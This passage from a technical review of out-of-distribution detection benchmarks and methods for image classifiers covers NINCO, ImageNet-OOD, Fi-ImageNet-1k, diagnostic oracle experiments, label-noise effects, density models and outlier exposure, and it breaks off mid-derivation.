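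*In or Out?* introduces NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 new classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein looked for varied and difficult classes, since choosing at random would require a list of everything a classifier might encounter, and nobody has one. Each class also had to fit no keyword of any ImageNet class. This excludes the Sumatran orangutan, because one ImageNet class has both "orangutan" and the scientific name of the Bornean species as keywords. The three researchers then inspected every image themselves and discarded any that showed part of an ImageNet object or that they were unsure about.

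Results varied widely between classes. The table shows some of the hardest classes for a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, the combination with the lowest average miss rate in the study.

| New class | Similar ImageNet class | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | Sea lion | 98% |
| Cat-faced spider | Barn spider | 91% |
| Donut | Bagel | 84% |
| Chicken quesadilla | Burrito | 73% |
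| Spaghetti bolognese | Carbonara | 69% |

Most people would struggle with the spiders but not with the donuts, so a class can be hard for a detector and easy for a person. The fur seal photographs contain enough information to identify the animal. A transformer trained on the much larger set of classes in ImageNet-21K labelled 92% of these photographs "fur seal" and 6% "sea lion".

An improved average can also come entirely from the easier classes. With the same transformer, the maximum logit had a lower average miss rate than maximum softmax probability, but it was no better on the hardest classes.

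### New classes in the style of the training images

A detector that cannot recognise new classes can still do well on a test if the outliers come from a different source of photographs than the in-distribution images. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to remove this cue by taking all their outliers from ImageNet-21K, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet-1K. The set has 31,807 images in 637 classes, with subjects such as fried eggs and capacitors.

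They excluded several kinds of class whose status was unclear:

- They removed broader and narrower versions of training classes. "Frozen dessert", for example, includes the training class "ice cream".
- They removed every class of living thing, because WordNet's categories for them overlap in ways that its hierarchy does not record. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle but is not listed as a broader category of "cattle".
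- They removed classes that a classifier might reasonably treat as part of a training class. A network that separates dogs from vehicles may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, and a cat then fits one of its classes.
- They removed classes that people cannot reliably tell apart in photographs, such as "viola" when "violin" is a training class.

The last step took 20 hours of choosing classes by hand and six more of checking images. The rules exclude many close relatives of the training classes, so ImageNet-OOD is difficult largely because its images are similar in style to the training images.

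Newer scores lost most of their advantage on this set. The table gives AUROC averaged over 13 convolutional networks. The images in OpenImage-O come from another collection.

| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% |

The best of the nine scores tested on ImageNet-OOD, based on cosine similarity, reached 80.7%, less than one point above the softmax baseline. The maximum logit gained 0.7 points because it ranked misclassified ImageNet images higher than the baseline did, not because it recognized new classes better. Both scores ranked the OOD images in about the same place.

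Yang and colleagues also show how strongly a change of style can affect these scores. When they zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, an ImageNet class, the classifier still identified it with 98% confidence. The photograph's ViM score fell from above those of 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images to above those of only 61.6%. Its softmax score was still higher than those of 95.3% of them.

### Images selected or generated with a classifier

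Researchers can also use a classifier to find hard cases. To make ImageNet-O, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019) ran a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-22K images whose labels were not ImageNet-1K classes. They kept images that the network assigned to a training class with high confidence, then selected 2,000 clear ones by hand. One shows a *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which resembles the training class "triceratops".

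Hendrycks and colleagues measured detection by AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, on a test with one OOD image for every five in-distribution images. A random ranking has an AUPR of about 16.7%. With maximum softmax probability as the score, ResNet-50 had 16.2%, a poor result that was likely because the OOD images had been selected using that network. But DenseNet-121 and VGG-19, which were not used in the selection, did about as badly, with 16.1% and 16.8%. The best network, a vision transformer called DeiT-base, reached only 24.8%. They conclude that different networks share the same weaknesses.

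However, if networks share only some of their weaknesses, such a test favours networks that were not used to select the images. Suppose two classifiers each miss 20% of all OOD images, and half of each one's misses are shared. On a test set made of the first classifier's misses, the first misses 100% and the second 50%. The second appears to have half the error rate of the first, although their error rates on the full range of images are equal.

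Results from Rozumnyi and colleagues only partly fit this pattern. With the best detector for each set, ResNet-50 missed 69.2% of ImageNet-O and 59.4% of NINCO, a gap of 9.8 points. The gap was only 1.1 points for EVA02-L, as expected if the selection made ImageNet-O especially hard for ResNet-50. But it was 12.5 points for DINOv3-7B, another large transformer, so other differences between the two datasets must also matter.

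Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, generated hard images instead of searching for them. They trained an image generator to make pictures that look like the training images but belong to no training class. To measure whether a picture belongs to a training class, they used an ensemble of T classifiers and computed

H(p̄) − (1/T) Σ_t H(p_t),

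where p_t is the vector of class probabilities from classifier t, p̄ is the average of these vectors, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If two classifiers are each certain of a different class, the value is log 2. If both give the same two classes 50% each, the value is zero, because they are uncertain but agree. The generator was trained to make this value high, on the assumption that classifiers disagree about unfamiliar classes.

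Ensembles and vision transformers were worse at detecting the generated images than standard OOD sets. Models that did better on the generated images also tended to do better on the standard sets. But the method uses the ensemble's disagreement as a substitute for a correct label, and classifiers can also disagree about an unusual picture of a familiar class.

### Unfamiliar objects against familiar backgrounds

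Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that classifiers associate hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels. A squirrel on a hummingbird feeder would therefore be a hard OOD input for a bird-species classifier, even though squirrels look nothing like hummingbirds.

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, distinguish the features that define a class from environmental features that merely accompany it. They found that detection became much worse as they increased the correlation between environmental features and labels in the training set.

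Suppose the "hummingbird" logit is the sum of a contribution from the bird and one from the feeder, and totals 10 on a typical training image. If the training photographs show hummingbirds in many places, the classifier has to rely on the bird, and the feeder might contribute only 1, so the squirrel's logit is 1. If every hummingbird appears at a feeder and no other bird does, the classifier can fit the training data just as well with the feeder contributing 8. The squirrel's logit is then 8, and a detector based on the maximum logit is much more likely to accept it.

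### OOD inputs altered to look familiar

A person can also deliberately alter an OOD image so that a detector accepts it, for example by changing the pixels of a flower photograph too slightly for anyone to notice before giving it to a leaf classifier. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) write in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* that such changes defeat many detectors. Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024) write in *RODEO* that detection can fall below chance under these attacks, even for detectors designed to resist them.

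### How annotators verified Fi-ImageNet-1k

ImageNet's makers searched the web for each class's keywords and had people check the results, but some wrong images passed. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-annotated all 50,000 validation images in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. Seven trained annotators worked through groups of related classes and marked the objects that stood out in each image, with suggestions from two vision models.

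The annotators left 2,597 images without a class. They marked 474 of these as showing no ImageNet class and 2,123 as uncertain. Rozumnyi and colleagues then examined every one of them, using five sources of evidence:

- a description from GPT-5.4, which could name an ImageNet class or anything else
- reverse image search, which sometimes led to the original photograph
- the original ImageNet label
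- the ImageNet classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the image
- the classes that Volkov and colleagues' annotators had often chosen in place of the original label.

One image that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray" shows a different fish, a Denison barb. Before accepting the image as OOD, the annotators had to compare it with all the similar classes on the last two lists.

Two annotators judged each image independently. To label it OOD, an annotator had to give the object a specific name outside ImageNet's classes and find no ImageNet object anywhere in the image. If the two agreed, their verdict was final. Otherwise a third annotator joined them, and the image counted as ambiguous unless all three agreed.

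| Earlier mark | OOD | Contains an ImageNet object | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ImageNet class (474 images) | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| Uncertain (2,123 images) | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| Total (2,597 images) | 655 | 962 | 980 |

An ImageNet class appeared in 42% of the images that the earlier annotators had marked as containing none. A test set built from those marks without a second check would therefore also have been badly contaminated.

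The 655 OOD images show 522 different concepts. In 358 of them, the object is a close relative of the original label, such as a tayra labelled "weasel" or a diesel locomotive labelled "electric locomotive". In the other 297, the connection is looser, as with a cloudy sky labelled "wool". Animals make up 58% of the set, and some species are hard to identify without expert knowledge, so a few errors may remain.

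### Miss rates on Fi-ImageNet-1k

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight classifiers, each with 21 post-hoc detectors. Their ID data were the 48,365 validation images that were neither OOD nor ambiguous. The table gives the FPR95 of the best detector for each classifier and test set.

| Classifier | Fi-ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-O | NINCO | iNaturalist plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.2% | 69.2% | 59.4% | 31.4% |
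| SwinV2-B | 73.3% | 38.4% | 32.0% | 1.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 69.2% | 32.8% | 26.3% | 1.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 69.0% | 31.9% | 24.2% | 1.5% |
| DINOv2-g | 68.7% | 30.6% | 29.3% | 0.9% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 67.8% | 22.7% | 17.0% | 0.8% |
| EVA02-L | 65.0% | 18.0% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| DINOv3-7B | 64.4% | 30.6% | 18.1% | 1.4% |

At a 5% false alarm rate, even the best combination misses nearly two thirds of the images in Fi-ImageNet-1k, compared with 95% for a random score. Better classifiers help much less on this set than on the others. Switching from ResNet-50 to EVA02-L cuts the miss rate by 72% on NINCO but by only 19% on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

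Better detectors also bring limited gains. For EVA02-L, maximum softmax probability misses 70.5% of the outliers and the best detector, Mahalanobis++, misses 65.0%. The choice of detector matters more for DINOv3-7B, where the ordinary Mahalanobis distance misses 93.0% and the relative version of Mahalanobis++ misses 64.4%. All the figures in the table are slightly optimistic because the researchers used the test outliers to pick the best of 21 detectors.

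Of the eight classifiers, only ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet-1K alone. Five others were also trained on labels from ImageNet-21K, which has many classes outside ImageNet-1K, and the two DINO models were trained on large collections of unlabelled images. The detectors use no OOD examples, but the networks may have already learned about some of the outlier classes during pretraining. In a larger comparison of 30 classifiers, the lowest FPR95 for a network trained only on ImageNet-1K was 74.5%. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K lowered the miss rate in all seven pairs of matched networks, by 4.7 points on average. Vision-language models given lists of possible outlier names did better than any of these classifiers, and their lowest miss rate was about 51%.

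### The sampling error of 655 images

Most of the other ImageNet OOD sets contain thousands of images, so Rozumnyi and colleagues calculated how far chance could affect a result from 655. For a fixed classifier, detector and threshold, each OOD image is either missed or caught. If the images are independent draws from a population in which the detector misses a share p, the measured miss rate is correct on average and has a standard error of

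√(p(1 − p)/n),

where n is the number of images. The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so the standard error is at most 1/(2√n). For 655 images this is 1.95 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval extends less than 3.9 points either way. At EVA02-L's miss rate of 65.0%, the standard error is 1.86 points.

They checked the formula by drawing 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of 14 other OOD sets. For every classifier and dataset, the average miss rate over the subsets was within 0.13 points of the full set's rate. On NINCO, EVA02-L's results had a standard deviation of 1.36 points across subsets, and the formula gives 1.38 when adjusted for drawing from a finite set.

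Chance therefore cannot explain why Fi-ImageNet-1k is harder than the other sets. Of those sets, the hardest for EVA02-L is a random selection of ImageNet-21K classes, with an FPR95 of 48.2%. That is 16.8 points lower than on Fi-ImageNet-1k, or about nine standard errors. But the sample is too small to rank detectors or classifiers that perform similarly. DINOv3-7B leads EVA02-L by only 0.6 points, a difference of four images.

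### What selection does to the miss rate

The sampling error describes how precisely the 655 images represent a larger population of similar images, and that population is unusual. Each photograph in Fi-ImageNet-1k first turned up in a search for an ImageNet class, and then a person mistakenly accepted it as a member of that class. Photographs of tayras that people recognised as not being weasels never entered ImageNet. The 65.0% is therefore EVA02-L's miss rate on OOD images that people had already misclassified, which are a small and difficult part of what a classifier might receive.

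ImageNet's training images probably contain similar mistakes, since they were collected and checked in a similar way. If some of the "weasels" in the training set are tayras, the classifier has learned to label tayras as weasels, and its detector has learned to score them as familiar. Part of the miss rate may therefore come from errors in the training labels, which no scoring rule can identify from the features alone. Volkov and colleagues re-annotated only the validation set, so the size of this effect is unknown.

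Verification also affected which images ended up in the set, because it removed 980 ambiguous ones. Some were too degraded to judge, and others showed an object that the annotators could not name with confidence. Detectors might miss these images at a different rate from the 655 that remained. Unlike ImageNet-O, the set does not depend on one classifier's confidence, so it should not be especially hard for any of the eight tested. But GPT-5.4 and a vision-language model helped the annotators decide, which may have favoured images that such models can name.

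The miss rate in use depends on how common such hard cases are. With Mahalanobis++, EVA02-L misses 65.0% of Fi-ImageNet-1k and 5.8% of OpenImage-O. If one OOD input in 50 resembles Fi-ImageNet-1k and the rest resemble OpenImage-O, the overall miss rate is 0.02 × 65.0 + 0.98 × 5.8 = 7.0%. If half of the OOD inputs resemble Fi-ImageNet-1k, as might happen when users of a wildlife app photograph many species missing from its training set, the rate is 35.4%.

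## Diagnostic experiments on why hard inputs are missed

A miss rate doesn't show why the detector accepted an input. For example, a tayra misclassified as a weasel may have the same features as a weasel, in which case no score computed from those features can separate the two. Alternatively, its features may differ in a way that barely affects the score. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from ID data alone, so they run diagnostic experiments that also use the outliers.

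Li and colleagues report a series of diagnostic experiments in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They conclude that a classifier trained only on ID data is unsuited to finding OOD inputs, and that small changes to the score will not fix this. Some of their experiments support this conclusion better than others.

### An oracle that has seen the outliers

Li and colleagues took four ImageNet classifiers (two ResNets and two vision transformers) and three OOD datasets (ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist). For each pairing of classifier and dataset, they trained an oracle, a linear classifier that learns to separate ID from OOD images using examples of both. The oracle uses the same feature vectors as a detector, and they measured its AUROC on unseen images.

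They also tried to improve the Mahalanobis distance with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They applied PCA to the ID and OOD features together, then computed the distance from only the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, choosing the number that gave the highest AUROC on each OOD dataset.

The ordinary Mahalanobis distance has an error of 1 − AUROC, which these results split into three parts:

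- The error from indistinguishable features is 1 minus the oracle's AUROC.
- The error from irrelevant features is the AUROC that the distance gains by using only the selected directions.
- The remainder is the gap between the distance with selected directions and the oracle.

Suppose the AUROC is 75% for the ordinary distance, 88% with the selected directions and 92% for the oracle. Of the ordinary distance's 25 points of error, 8 come from indistinguishable features, 13 from irrelevant features and 4 from other causes.

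In the experiments, selecting directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers, it nearly closed the gap to the oracle. But on the hardest OOD data, even the oracle could not cleanly separate OOD inputs from in-distribution ones.

Li and colleagues call the oracle's error irreducible, but a linear classifier can't establish that. If ID features lie at −1 and +1 and OOD features at 0, no linear classifier ranks them better than chance, yet the distance to the nearest ID value separates them perfectly. The oracle also uses only the last hidden layer, and earlier layers may contain information that is missing from it. The oracle's error therefore estimates how much the features overlap, and a better classifier might lower it.

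### Features that the classifier never learned

A small experiment by Li and colleagues shows how features can overlap. They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then gave it pictures of dogs. In a plot of the two main feature directions, the dogs lay almost entirely on top of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance.

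A network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks using only features that dogs also have, such as fur or legs, so training on these classes does not require it to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs.

The logits can fail in the same way. A LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, learned to separate automobiles from trucks and then labelled dogs as trucks. Its confidence on the dogs had nearly the same distribution as its confidence on real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the dogs from the trucks.

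A network with a thousand classes has to learn many more distinctions, so these toy cases show how overlap arises but not how often it occurs in such a network. The oracle gives a better estimate of that frequency for ImageNet.

### Differences that the score drowns out

Irrelevant features are hard to remove because the useful directions can differ between kinds of outlier. When Li and colleagues kept only the 32 main directions of ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD in one of the vision transformers, detection of ImageNet-OOD improved, but Textures and iNaturalist became considerably harder to detect.

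The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are both meant to identify useful directions from ID data. On ImageNet-OOD with the vision transformers, they performed little or no better than the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, and sometimes worse. The Mahalanobis distance restricted to directions selected using OOD images outperformed both methods on all four networks.

Balachandran explains how irrelevant directions can take over the score. Let Δ be the difference between the mean OOD and mean ID feature vectors, λ_i the variance of ID features along direction i, and s_i the share of ‖Δ‖² that lies along it. The squared Mahalanobis distance between the two means is

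‖Δ‖² Σ_i s_i / λ_i.

Suppose one direction has a variance of 10 and holds 99.5% of the difference, and another has a variance of 0.05 and holds 0.5%. Dividing each share by its variance gives contributions of 0.0995 and 0.1, so the second direction counts for slightly more. Estimating the variances from a finite sample makes this worse, because a small error in a tiny variance changes the detector's score a lot.

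In four settings that Balachandran measured, 86% to 94% of the difference lay in the 10% of directions with the highest variance. The 10% with the lowest variance held at most 0.5% of the difference but contributed 9% to 27% of the Mahalanobis distance's separation. Replacing the Mahalanobis distance with the Euclidean distance raised AUROC from 86.8% to 90.8% for one pair of text datasets but lowered it from 83.8% to 80.8% for another.

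### Label uncertainty and OOD uncertainty

Scores based on the logits have a further weakness. Maximum softmax probability measures label uncertainty, which is doubt about which training class an input belongs to. Using it to detect OOD inputs relies on label uncertainty rising together with OOD uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the input belongs to any training class.

A classifier can assign a low maximum probability to a familiar input or a high one to an unfamiliar input. Suppose a photograph shows a cup on a desk, and both objects are training classes. If the logits are (5, 5, 0), each object gets a probability of about 50%, so the detector may raise a false alarm. If a dog, which is not a training class, gets (5, 0, 0) because it resembles one, its maximum probability is 98.7% and the detector accepts it. The energy score would rank these two inputs correctly, at 5.7 for the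 photograph and 5.0 for the dog, but it does not avoid the problem in practice.

Li and colleagues examined the false alarms using human annotations of how many labels fit each ImageNet image. Images with several correct labels had much higher uncertainty than other ID images under every logit score. When these images served as the ID data and ImageNet-OOD as the outliers, AUROC was only about 60%.

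The "striped" class of Textures served as the example of missed inputs, and all the logit scores performed close to chance on it. Some of the striped photographs may show zebras, and confidence on those would be correct, so the example is weaker than it looks. The wider results do not depend on that class. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, maximum softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

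Combining feature-based and logit-based scores helps only if they fail on different inputs. Li and colleagues added the Mahalanobis distance to maximum softmax probability after putting both on the same scale. The sum improved detection of Textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. If a network gives a dog and a cat the same features, it also gives them the same logits, so no combination of these scores can separate them.

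### Mistakes on familiar classes

Misclassified ID images often have uncertain labels, so a detector may confuse them with outliers. To see how label errors affect detection, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, tested 20 post-hoc detectors on 396 classifiers, most of them trained on partly incorrect labels. With about 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the median AUROC fell by more than five points.

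They then measured how well each detector separated misclassified ID images from OOD images. Maximum softmax probability had a median AUROC of about 50%, no better than chance. Only four methods reached 60%: the Mahalanobis distance, a multi-layer version of it, ViM, and GRAM, which compares correlations among features at several depths with the range seen on ID data.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) repeated the comparison with 56 ResNet-50 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet in different ways. The table gives AUROC averaged over the networks and four groups of OOD data.

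| Score | Correctly classified ID vs OOD | Misclassified ID vs OOD | Correctly classified vs misclassified ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

Maximum softmax probability is good at finding the classifier's mistakes, so a low value can indicate either a misclassified ID input or an OOD one. GRAM cannot find these mistakes, but they don't affect its OOD detection either. The confusion therefore mainly affects scores that measure confidence, rather than every detector built from ID data. However, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that GRAM often did worse than chance on the two kinds of network they tested besides ResNet-18.

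These results also help to explain why more accurate classifiers can seem better at detection. If a classifier has accuracy A, its overall AUROC is

A × AUROC_correct + (1 − A) × AUROC_wrong,

where the two terms compare OOD images with correctly and incorrectly classified ID images. With the softmax figures in the table, raising accuracy from 76% to 90% would lift AUROC from 85.2% to 88.4%, even if the classifier were no better at recognising outliers in either comparison.

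Four detectors tested on CIFAR-10 in *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2024) also had more trouble telling outliers from ID images when the classifier got the ID images wrong. FPR95 ranged from 11% to 37% for correctly classified ID images and from 39% to 85% for misclassified ones. One of the four, introduced in the paper, learns during training to lower its confidence on images that the classifier gets wrong, using these mistakes as stand-ins for outliers. It fails when the classifier makes too few mistakes. On a classifier of handwritten digits, its AUROC against textures fell from 95.5% to 7.9% as training accuracy rose from 88% to 98%.

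An alarm on a misclassified image can be useful, as with familiar classes in a new style. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues that a monitor should be judged by whether it discards wrong predictions, wherever the input comes from. Yang and colleagues, who made ImageNet-OOD, separate new-class detection from failure detection. The difference matters if the next step, such as adding a new class to the classifier, depends on the cause of the alarm.

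### Larger networks and other training recipes

More training data and larger networks give richer features. The table shows the range of FPR95 across the four logit scores that Li and colleagues tested on a ResNet-50 and on the largest network in their study, a DINOv2 vision transformer pretrained on internet images.

| OOD dataset | ResNet-50 | Largest DINOv2 transformer |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOD | 77–82% | 45–56% |
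| Textures | 52–66% | 33–48% |

The oracle improves too, but slowly. On ImageNet-OOD, the error from indistinguishable features is still above 5% for the largest DINOv2 network. This error is the share of pairs of ID and OOD images that the oracle ranks the wrong way round, not the share of outliers that look identical to ID images.

The best of six detectors scored below the oracle on all 12 networks compared. Choosing the right directions for the Mahalanobis distance closed much of the gap, so a large part of the error comes from how the detector uses the features, in large networks as well as small ones.

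Some of the gain from pretraining may come from seeing the outlier classes in advance. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD's images, showed a jump in AUROC on ImageNet-OOD with almost no change in accuracy.

A more elaborate training recipe can make detection worse. Krumpl and colleagues varied only the recipe, keeping the architecture and training images the same. AUROC, averaged over 21 detectors, rose with model accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50. Above that, it declined slightly (rank correlation −0.08), by an amount that depended on the detector. Recipes such as MixUp, which trains on blends of two images, compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, so ID and OOD scores overlap more.

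ASH, SCALE and ReAct performed best or nearly best on the standard network, probably because researchers had developed them on similar networks. The type of OOD data accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the match between detector and network accounted for 21%. Some misses therefore come from pairing a detector with a network whose activations it does not suit.

### Bayesian uncertainty and ensembles

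A Bayesian classifier keeps a range of plausible parameter sets instead of a single one. The disagreement between these sets is called epistemic uncertainty, and Mukhoti and colleagues used it to generate hard images. Many researchers expect it to increase with distance from the training data, which would make it a natural OOD score.

Li and colleagues object that disagreement also depends on how much ID data the classifier has seen. As the amount of data grows, the range of plausible parameters shrinks toward a single value and the disagreement disappears, even though OOD inputs still exist.

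They tested this by training a Bayesian last layer on ResNet-18 features to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, uncertainty about the layer's parameters shrank and out-of-distribution detection got worse, approaching that of an ordinary classifier.

The experiment covers only the last layer. With fixed features, enough ID data determine that layer's weights, so disagreement must vanish. Each network in a deep ensemble learns its own features, and ID data constrain the networks only on ID inputs, so they could still disagree about a flower no matter how many leaves they were trained on. Li and colleagues extend their argument to ensembles but don't report testing one. Their result shows that Bayesian uncertainty can fail as an OOD score, but it doesn't show that disagreement between separately trained networks always fails.

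### Density models that prefer foreign images

Generative models do not depend on features learned to separate classes, but they often assign higher likelihood to OOD images than to ID images. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik (2022) treat this failure as established and defend likelihood ratios as the principled alternative.

A better density model does not always detect outliers better. Li and colleagues tested this by training different sizes of RealNVP, a model that computes likelihoods exactly, on celebrity faces and using CIFAR-10 images as outliers. The versions with the lowest likelihood on new faces detected outliers poorly, but beyond a certain point, AUROC fell as the likelihood improved.

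They found a clearer conflict between modeling ID features well and detecting OOD inputs when they studied the features of a ResNet-50. The Mahalanobis distance corresponds to a Gaussian model of those features. As they gradually replaced its covariance matrix with the identity matrix, the model fit ID features worse and worse, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose at every step.

A density model that fits ID inputs poorly can still detect outliers better than the correct model. For example, when ID inputs come from N(0, 1) and OOD inputs from N(2, 1), flagging inputs with low density under the correct model gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A model centred at −10 gives 92.1%, because its density falls to the right, where the outliers are. It would do correspondingly badly on outliers to the left.

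Li and colleagues scored images by the loss of a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet. This score worked reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures, where the model often reconstructed images accurately although it had never trained on them. Repeating patterns may be easy to denoise, an effect that Javid and colleagues later analysed in *DUO*.

A density model also captures finer distinctions than the designer needs. Suppose half the training images show dogs of 1,000 breeds and half show cats of 10 breeds, with each breed equally common within its species. Each dog breed is then 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that captures breed frequencies rates every dog as far more unusual than any cat. A designer who wants to detect other animals would need a model of species instead.

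Some methods replace density with typicality, testing whether an input has the properties that most ID inputs share. The result depends on which property is tested. For example, if ID inputs are vectors of 10,000 independent draws from N(0, 1), nearly all have a length close to 100 and entries that average within a few hundredths of zero. The vector of zeros has the highest density and a typical average, but its length is far from typical. The vector of ones has a length of exactly 100, but its average is 100 standard deviations from zero.

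### Decodable but not detectable

Balachandran compared a supervised reader with ID-only detectors in July 2026, after correcting the leak in the document benchmark. The comparison covers 19 clean settings and seven datasets of images, text and scanned documents. Like the oracle, the reader is a linear classifier trained on both ID and OOD examples. Its AUROC was between 87% and 100%.

The ID-only detectors usually did worse than the reader. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and house numbers as the outliers, the best detector was only 0.1 points behind. In most near-OOD settings the gap was 2 to 10 points. It reached 28.7 points when the outliers were newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, which the reader detected with an AUROC of 88.2% and the best detector with 59.5%.

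Balachandran calls such outliers "decodable but not detectable". The phrase fits the Mac posts much better than the house numbers, which both methods detected almost perfectly. The comparison is also uneven, because the reader used measurements of how a network responds when some of its attention heads are switched off, while the standard detectors used the network's ordinary features. In one other setting, which used random noise instead of switching off heads, the Mahalanobis distance beat the reader, at 94.0% against 91.8%.

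The same study's audit of standard image benchmarks gives a fairer comparison, because the reader and the detectors used the same features. The table shows some of the results.

| Classifier | OOD dataset | Supervised reader | Best ID-only detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | CIFAR-10 | 97.7% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 94.2% | 92.6% |
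| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | CIFAR-100 | 97.1% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Textures | 100% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | MNIST digits | 100% | 75.3% |

Switching from the ResNet-50 to the transformer reduced the first gap from 31.8 points to 5.8. The MNIST result shows that a large gap can also occur on images that look nothing like the training data.

An earlier version of the paper reported that the gap grows as the outliers become more similar to the ID data. Balachandran has retracted this claim because the similarity measure was itself a detection score. With an independent measure, the correlation weakened from −0.79 to −0.04.

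### Is the approach misconceived?

In *Position*, an earlier conference version of the argument, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) say that a classifier trained only on ID classes cannot be expected to identify OOD inputs. Balachandran agrees that an ID-only detector cannot determine which direction separates the outliers, and responds that the gap between reader and detectors is another instance of the gap Li, Lu and colleagues describe.

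The claim is too strong as a description of how detectors perform. Having unusual features is not the same as being OOD, but the two often coincide when an image plainly differs from the training classes. In Balachandran's comparison on shared features, the best ID-only detector had an AUROC above 90% on 15 of 18 far-OOD pairs. Large networks also have low miss rates on iNaturalist's plants.

Some errors can be corrected without OOD data. Mahalanobis++ improved on the ordinary Mahalanobis distance by normalising the features, which requires only ID data. Li and colleagues did not include this fix in their comparison, so it might have corrected some of the error they attribute to irrelevant features.

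Their argument is strongest for outliers that resemble a training class, because the detector has no large overall difference to rely on and the few directions that matter vary with the kind of outlier. The oracle still succeeds on most of these images, so the features usually contain the necessary information. A designer who knows which outliers to expect could choose the directions accordingly, but this wouldn't work for a detector that must catch every possible outlier.

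## Controlled comparisons with outlier exposure

Outlier exposure trains the classifier on real outliers, so detection no longer relies entirely on guesses about which feature directions matter. If the network, the ID data and the test sets stay the same with and without exposure, the difference in error rates measures how much worse the detector performs without outliers. Few published comparisons hold all three fixed, and the results depend heavily on which outliers the network trained on.

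### The loss and one training step

Hendrycks and colleagues train a classifier with K classes to minimise

E_ID[−log f_y(x)] + λ E_out[−(1/K) Σ_c log f_c(x′)].

Here f_c is the softmax probability of class c, x is an ID image with correct class y, and x′ is an image from the auxiliary set. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The second term is lowest when the network gives each of the K classes probability 1/K on an outlier. The constant λ weights the second term, and Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images.

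Each training step uses a batch of ID images and a batch of outliers. Li and colleagues, for example, used 128 ID images and 256 outliers per step. The training program computes the logits of all the images, averages each loss term over its own batch, adds the two terms and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the sum.

Suppose a three-class network gives the logits (5, 0, 0) both to an ID image of the first class and to an outlier. Both images then have a probability of 98.7% for that class. With λ = 0.5, their effects on the step are very different:

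| | ID image | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the loss | 0.013 | 1.67 |
| Slope of the loss in the first logit | −0.013 | 0.327 |
| Slope in each of the other logits | 0.007 | −0.163 |

Training moves the logits against the slope, so the outlier lowers the first logit and raises the other two. The ID image, which the network already classifies correctly, has almost no effect at first. As the outlier's probabilities even out, its effect weakens and that of the ID image grows. If the two images have different features, the network can learn to give the first class nearly 100% on the ID image and 33% on the outlier. If the network cannot distinguish them, the two effects balance when the first class gets 77.8% on both images.

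After training, the detector scores inputs in the same way as it would without exposure.

### What the loss estimates

The balance at 77.8% is one case of a general formula. Let p(x) be the density of ID inputs, q(x) the density of the training outliers, and P(c|x) the true probability of class c for an ID input at x. A network flexible enough to minimise the loss at every point gives

f_c(x) = w(x) P(c|x) + [1 − w(x)]/K, where w(x) = p(x)/[p(x) + λq(x)].

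Its maximum softmax probability is therefore

1/K + w(x) [max_c P(c|x) − 1/K].

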